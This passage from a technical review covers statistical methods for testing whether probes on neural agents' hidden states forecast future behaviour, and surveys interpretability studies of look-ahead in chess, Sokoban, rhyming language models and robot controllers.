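Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, avoid the jump by cutting r steps from each end of one series and sliding the other past it, from −r to r steps. They count the shifts that match at least as well as the true alignment, including the true alignment, and divide by r + 1 to get a p-value. With r = 19, the true alignment must match better than all 38 others to reach 1/20 = 0.05. Dividing by the number of alignments, 39, would be too lenient because neighbouring shifts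 are nearly identical. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, had independently proved an equivalent test valid.

The statistical test requires one of the series to be stationary, but data from an agent's run often isn't, because programs are more likely to pass their tests near the end of the run. Runs are also short. Cutting 19 steps from each end of a 52-step run leaves 14 steps.

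The block bootstrap, which Molinari and colleagues used for OpenVLA, estimates the uncertainty of a score. It draws blocks of consecutive steps at random, with replacement, until they add up to the original amount of data, then recomputes the score. The spread of scores over many repetitions gives a confidence interval. The blocks have to be much longer than the span over which the signal stays correlated with itself. If a probe's error has an autocorrelation of 0.95, blocks of 10 steps give less than half the correct standard error for the average error, and blocks of 100 steps give about 90% of it.

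Since most runs are shorter than 100 steps, it is simpler to resample whole tasks. With 500 tasks, researchers draw 500 at random with replacement, keep every run and step of each, and recompute the skill score. This accounts for similarity between neighbouring steps and between runs of the same task. If the average errors of two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs of each of 500 tasks give about as much information as 5,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 900, independent runs.

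### Testing a difference in skill

To claim anticipation, researchers have to show that the probe beats the reference by more than luck would explain. Separate confidence intervals for the two forecasts can hide a real difference, because both do badly on the same difficult tasks.

Suppose the average Brier score over 100 tasks is 0.20 for the probe and 0.21 for the reference. Both scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across tasks, and their correlation is 0.95. If researchers treat the scores as independent, the averages differ by only 0.7 standard errors. If they instead subtract one score from the other within each task, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and their average is 3.2 standard errors from zero.

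Feghhi and colleagues used a paired test to check whether an untrained GPT2-XL predicts brain activity better than sentence length and position alone. It was significantly better in fewer than 2% of the small brain regions they tested, when chance alone should produce about 5%. In one of the experiments, they treated 384 sentences from 96 passages as independent. This normally makes a difference too easy to find, so the negative result is more convincing.

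Economists usually compare forecasts with a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. Let d be the reference's loss minus the probe's loss at each moment, with average d̄ over n moments. For horizon k, the test statistic is:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), where V = γ(0) + 2[γ(1) + … + γ(k − 1)]

Here γ(j) is the covariance between values of d that are j steps apart. The sum accounts for the overlap between forecasts. At a horizon of 25, the forecasts made at steps 20 and 21 share 24 steps, so an unexpected edit at step 30 can make both wrong. If the autocorrelation of d falls linearly to zero at 25 steps, 10,000 moments provide only as much information as 400 independent ones.

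This test suits a single long series, such as monthly inflation. For agents, it would have to estimate 24 covariances from runs of about 52 steps, and the probe's mistakes may persist longer than the overlap. Averaging d within each task and testing the averages avoids both problems.

A different problem arises when one predictor's inputs include all of the other's, as in conditional probing. If the hidden state adds nothing to the reference's inputs, the two forecasts become nearly identical with enough training data. The average difference and its standard error then both approach zero, so the usual significance thresholds can be wrong.

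The larger probe also has to learn weights for thousands of useless inputs, which makes its forecasts slightly worse. Adding 4,000 useless inputs to an ordinary regression with 100,000 independent training cases raises its squared error on new data by about 4%. The larger probe can therefore forecast worse than the smaller one even if the hidden state contains a little information about the future. Clark and West proposed correcting for this by subtracting the average squared difference between the two forecasts from the larger model's average squared error.

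The claim that a particular trained probe forecasts better than the reference doesn't need the correction, because we can keep both fixed and compare their losses on new tasks. The correction is for the claim that the hidden state contains *some* additional information, even if the probe hasn't learned to use it well.

Researchers often test many layers, horizons and labels. Testing 40 layers, 10 horizons and 4 labels takes 1,600 tests, and about 80 would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Dividing the significance threshold by 1,600 guards against false findings but is too strict, because neighbouring layers and horizons give similar results. Feghhi and colleagues instead controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. No region remained significant after that correction.

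When researchers swap labels between runs, they can also record the highest score across all layers and horizons for each random pairing. If the highest score with the real labels exceeds 95% of these, picking the best layer and horizon is unlikely to explain it. Alternatively, they can choose the layer and horizon on one set of tasks and run a single test on another.

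## From predictive skill to evidence of planning

Suppose a probe beats every reference forecast by more than luck would explain. The hidden states then contain information about the future that the references lack, but it is still unclear where this information comes from and whether the agent uses it. For example, a probe might predict several steps early that a robot will lift a mug, for any of these reasons:

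- The hidden state describes the present in finer detail than the reference does. It may include the gripper's speed, or the fact that the gripper has just closed around the handle, which in this robot's routine always comes before lifting.
- The hidden state and the future have a common cause. The instructions say to lift the mug, and they affect both the current hidden state and the later actions. But the robot may reread its instructions at every step and never use what the probe found.
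- The network computed something for its current output that also happens to help with later ones. It may locate the handle to aim the gripper now, and the handle's location will matter again during the lift.
- The network represents the lifted mug and chooses its current movement accordingly.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Researchers can test for finer detail by adding past positions and actions to the reference, but they can add only what they think to record. To separate the other explanations, they have to examine how the network learned the feature, or change the hidden state and see what happens.

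### Why a network stores what it will need later

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why their hidden states should contain anything useful for predicting later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two possible explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes a feature because it will help at later positions, even if it is irrelevant to the current prediction. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes features for the current prediction that turn out to be useful later too.

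Pre-caching is possible because later positions can read the hidden states of earlier ones. When the model makes a mistake at position 40, training adjusts the computation there and also the computation at position 30 that it relied on. Wu and colleagues blocked the adjustment to earlier positions and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but it wasn't trained to prepare them for later use. If it does about as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance without pre-caching.

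The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model reads random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one, but occasionally it has to add up sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers x. Computing each sine when its number appears is easier than computing all ten at once. The ordinary model learned to compute the sines early even when it needed the sum only 1% of the time and so never used about 90% of them. Its scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. The ordinary model was preparing without predicting, because the numbers are random and each stored sine describes only the current one.

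On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. GPT-2, a small language model, had a logarithmic score of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better). A version that could see only the current token scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept (5.33 − 3.40)/(5.33 − 3.28), or 94%, of the benefit of reading the earlier text. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

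Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another origin, which they call circuit sharing. A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at some positions will also appear at positions where it doesn't help. They trained a network on games of Othello and estimated what had led it to represent squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. In their units, the 95% interval was 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing and 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching. So a network may have learned a feature that is useless for the current output for some reason other than preparing for future outputs.

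All of this concerns how a feature arose in training, which doesn't show how the network uses it now. Later steps may rely heavily on a breadcrumb, and a network may never use a feature it learned to prepare, as with most of the sines.

### Actions and their consequences

An agent causes part of its own future. If a probe predicts that a door will be open in three steps, it may be detecting that the agent is about to push the door, that doors open when pushed, or both. An agent can represent its next actions without representing their effects. Ordinary runs can't easily separate these possibilities because they show only what followed the actions the agent took, so researchers have to ask what would have followed other actions.

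Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the robot controller OpenVLA. In a simulated task, the robot puts a white mug and a yellow-and-white mug on two plates. The researchers saved the simulator's state at 404 moments and restarted it 32 times from each, with a different sequence of eight actions every time. One sequence was the robot's own choice and the other 31 were variations on it. Probes then predicted how far each mug would move. On episodes that the researchers had not used for training, R squared for the change was:

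| Information used | White mug, height | Yellow-and-white mug, height | Yellow-and-white mug, x coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state only | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.656 |
| Hidden state plus actions | 0.877 | 0.864 | 0.801 |
| Hidden state multiplied by actions | 0.918 | 0.923 | 0.901 |

In the middle row, an action has the same effect in every situation, while in the bottom row its effect can depend on the hidden state.

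The score in the top row is already high, although that probe isn't given the actions the simulator will carry out. Jeong and colleagues explain that the robot's own choice depends only on the hidden state, and that the other action sequences resemble that choice. When they predict the white mug's later height instead of the change, the probe without the actions already has a skill of 0.77 against estimated persistence, compared with 0.85 for the full probe.

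The difference between the bottom two rows is the better evidence about how the environment responds. Letting the effect of an action depend on the hidden state removes 33% to 61% of the remaining error across the six mug coordinates. The researchers conclude that the hidden state encodes what an action will do to the objects. However, the hidden state may encode only that the gripper is holding a mug, while the probe learns from the trial actions that a held mug moves with the gripper. One could test this by giving a reference forecast the true positions and the state of the gripper, and letting it multiply them by the actions in the same way.

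### Looking ahead in chess

Interventions on the hidden state can show whether an agent uses what a probe detects. Almost any large disturbance will change behaviour, so researchers also need a control intervention.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program explores possible continuations, but they used only the network, which picks a move from the current position in a single pass. The network has a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate.

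For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that strongly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original position and replaced the hidden state of a single square with the one from the altered position. The most interesting square is the third move's target, where the rook lands in the example. Replacing its hidden state in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares that were neither directly altered nor the target of the first or third move, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

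A further experiment makes it less likely that the third move's target square matters for a reason unrelated to the future, such as being poorly defended now. The network's attention heads move information between squares, and some of them follow the moves of one kind of piece. Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the target square through the heads that matched the piece due to land there. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, and so did blocking information from a random square. The network therefore seems to compute what the rook could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

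A probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. That control shows the probe didn't solve the puzzles by itself.

These results come from positions chosen because they seemed to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects are weaker in the other 17% of the chosen positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, where the probe's accuracy was low but above that for a random network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a network can look ahead and not act on the result, because preferences learned in training can override look-ahead.

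### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied agents called DRCs, which learn the game by trial and error and have no built-in simulator. Like the chess network, a DRC has a hidden state for each square.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict which direction the agent would next enter each square from and which direction it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. These probes did far better than equivalent probes on the raw board, which contains the whole present state but not in a form that lets a linear probe compute a route.

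The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level. The probes' forecasts improved during those steps even though the board didn't change, so the improvement must come from further computation.

They then designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden states along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In some levels these were routes for the agent itself, and in others they were routes for pushing a box. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. The controls used vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

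| Layer | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In five of the six comparisons, random vectors alone sent the agent or box the long way about 30% of the time. The box intervention in layer 1 succeeded 56.2% of the time and its random control 31.5%, so the intervention eliminated only (56.2 − 31.5)/(100 − 31.5), or 36%, of the control's failures. The intervention on the agent's route in layer 3 eliminated 98%.

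Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used standard difficult levels and edited the hidden state of only one square at a time. Their probe for box direction had an F1 of 86.4% and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Edits made the box move in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time, and many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked without obviously trapping the box.

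The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 of 72.3%, but edits worked only 7.1% of the time, compared with 90% or more for Bush and colleagues. But Bush and colleagues had edited a whole route, in levels where both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square, and they suspect that the others still contained the old plan. The 7.1% is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores its planned route.

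The agent also sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, although every step reduces its reward. The box probe's F1 rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these detours, compared with 0.60 at other times. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early detours, which suggests that it had learned to use them for extra computation. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later read the agent's plan directly from individual channels of the hidden state, without a probe.

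### Planning a rhyme

Results for language models are less consistent. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models on rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", a model might end the second with "night", about eight tokens after the line break. They trained probes to predict the second line's final word from the hidden state at the line break.

In an initial test on general text, a probe for the token eight positions ahead did no better than a forecast based on word frequencies. The rhyme probes, which were tested on couplets, did much better, so they weren't just detecting something that hidden states contain in any text.

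However, the word "fright" could still be a common cause. It affects the hidden state at the line break, and the model can also attend directly to it when choosing a rhyme. To test whether the model uses the hidden state, Ma and Rui ran each model on a similar line ending in "fear", copied the hidden state at the line break into the run with "fright", and let the model write the second line. If the model relies on that hidden state, the new line should tend to rhyme with "fear".

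When the researchers replaced the best single layer in Gemma-3-27B, 63% of completions took the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). When they replaced all layers at once, 67% did so in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in each of the other 13 models. In most of these models, replacing the hidden state at the rhyme word was much more effective than replacing it at the line break. In Qwen3-32B, for example, it changed the rhyme 76% of the time, compared with 1%. Hardly any completions took the new rhyme in the controls, where the researchers inserted a vector of zeros or a hidden state from an unrelated sentence at the rhyme word.

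Most of the models therefore attend back to the rhyme word. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, probes could still find the rhyme at the line break, but the models barely used it there. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the hidden state at the line break may contain only the sound that the line has to end in, so the experiment doesn't show that the model has already chosen "night".

### Predicting agents from plans and simulations

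Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much an agent's internal computations help an observer predict its behavior. They trained four kinds of Sokoban agent and tried to predict each agent's next five actions. They also painted a random empty tile blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. They compared a neural network that received only the current board and action with one that also received the agent's internal state, a comparison that resembles conditional probing.

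MuZero, one of the four, plans explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. When the predictor also received the sequence of moves MuZero had explored most, it got all five actions right in 87% of cases instead of 40%, a skill of 0.78 against the reference.

The gains were smaller for a DRC and for IMPALA, an agent that shows no sign of planning. The paper reports a moderate improvement in predicting both agents' actions, though Chung and colleagues' slides describe the improvement for IMPALA as minimal. Chung and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may contain plans or may represent the present board in a form that is easier to learn from, but they don't decide between these explanations.

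Hidden states didn't improve predictions about the blue tile for either agent. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agents ignore the tile because it doesn't affect their reward. But whether an agent stands on the tile depends on its route, and for any square, Bush and colleagues could read from a DRC's hidden state at that square whether the agent would enter it. Their agent had trained for ten times as long, which may account for the difference. Chung and colleagues' predictor may also have failed to match the tile's position on the board with the right part of the hidden state.

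The researchers also let the DRC and IMPALA act in a learned simulation of the game, and gave the predictor the resulting moves and boards. This worked better than using MuZero's plans for predicting both the actions and the tile. But when the researchers made the learned models less accurate, action predictions from simulations generally got worse by more than those from explicit plans. Someone who only wants to know what an agent will do may not need its hidden states if a good simulation is available. However, the success of a simulation isn't evidence that the agent has foresight, since simulation works for IMPALA too.

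### Skill without use, and use without a successful probe

Like the rhyme experiment, the robot study of Jeong and colleagues shows why a probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. They pushed the hidden state along the direction a probe uses to read the white mug's current height, and the mug ended up 2.2 mm *lower* than when they pushed the opposite way. They then used the action-conditioned probe and the part of the network that produces actions to calculate which change in the hidden state should raise the mug. Pushing in this new direction left the mug 12.9 mm higher than pushing the opposite way. This confirms the probe's predictions about the effects of actions, but not that the robot uses such predictions to choose its actions.

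A probe's failure doesn't show that the agent has no plan either, since a linear probe can miss information that depends on a combination of features. The successful chess probe multiplied the hidden states of two squares together, a design that Jenner and colleagues copied from an important attention head. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each possible plan is, which an agent might use to compare plans. They didn't find one, but they have low confidence that the agent doesn't search, since it might compare plans in some other way.

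Interventions can fail for similar reasons. The network may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the edit may be too weak. An edit can also be so strong that it produces a hidden state unlike any that normally occurs, in which case we learn little about the agent's usual behaviour from its response. Copying hidden states from other runs, as in the chess and rhyme studies, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the copied part may not fit the rest.

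### When an agent rightly expects no change

A probe can beat persistence only by predicting changes, but an agent may look ahead to prevent them. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (Hayes, 2026) draws on a distinction from biology between systems that restore a variable after it deviates and systems that prepare for a need before it arises. If an agent always finds food before its energy runs low, "energy is sufficient" will be true at every step, and persistence will predict it perfectly.

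Suppose a coding agent's program passes its tests at 1,000 moments, and at 100 of them the most obvious edit would break it. An agent without foresight makes all 100 bad edits, so persistence is right 90% of the time. A better agent foresees 90 of the failures and avoids them, so persistence is right 99% of the time. Better foresight therefore leaves fewer changes for a probe to predict. A probe that perfectly decodes the better agent's expectations will forecast "still passing" at every moment, including the ten where the agent is wrong, so its skill against persistence is exactly 0.

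Stability alone doesn't prove foresight either. The informative cases are those where the agent averted a possible change, and the Sokoban studies come close. The label "never" means the agent is predicted to leave a square alone. Adding the "never" vector along the short route helped send the agent the other way, though the figures don't separate this vector's effect from that of the direction vector. The agent studied by Taufeeque and colleagues also resisted edits that would have trapped a box. It may have detected the danger, but the researchers point out that the unedited squares may simply have contradicted the edit.

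A more direct test would restore saved states and try other actions, as Jeong and colleagues did with the mugs. For a coding agent, researchers could generate ten alternative edits at each moment, apply each to a copy of the program and run the tests. If six of the ten break the program, persistence is wrong about those six, and a probe could do better. The probe would receive the hidden state from before the agent chose its edit and a description of one alternative, and predict whether that alternative breaks the program. The reference would receive the same description and the present program, but not the hidden state. Including every sampled moment and every alternative avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

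If the probe beats the forecast that nothing changes, the hidden state helps to predict which edits are dangerous. Researchers could test whether the agent uses this information to avoid those edits by altering the hidden state so that the probe rates a dangerous edit as safe. If the agent then makes that edit more often than after a control change of the same size, its expectation of damage was probably helping to keep the program intact.
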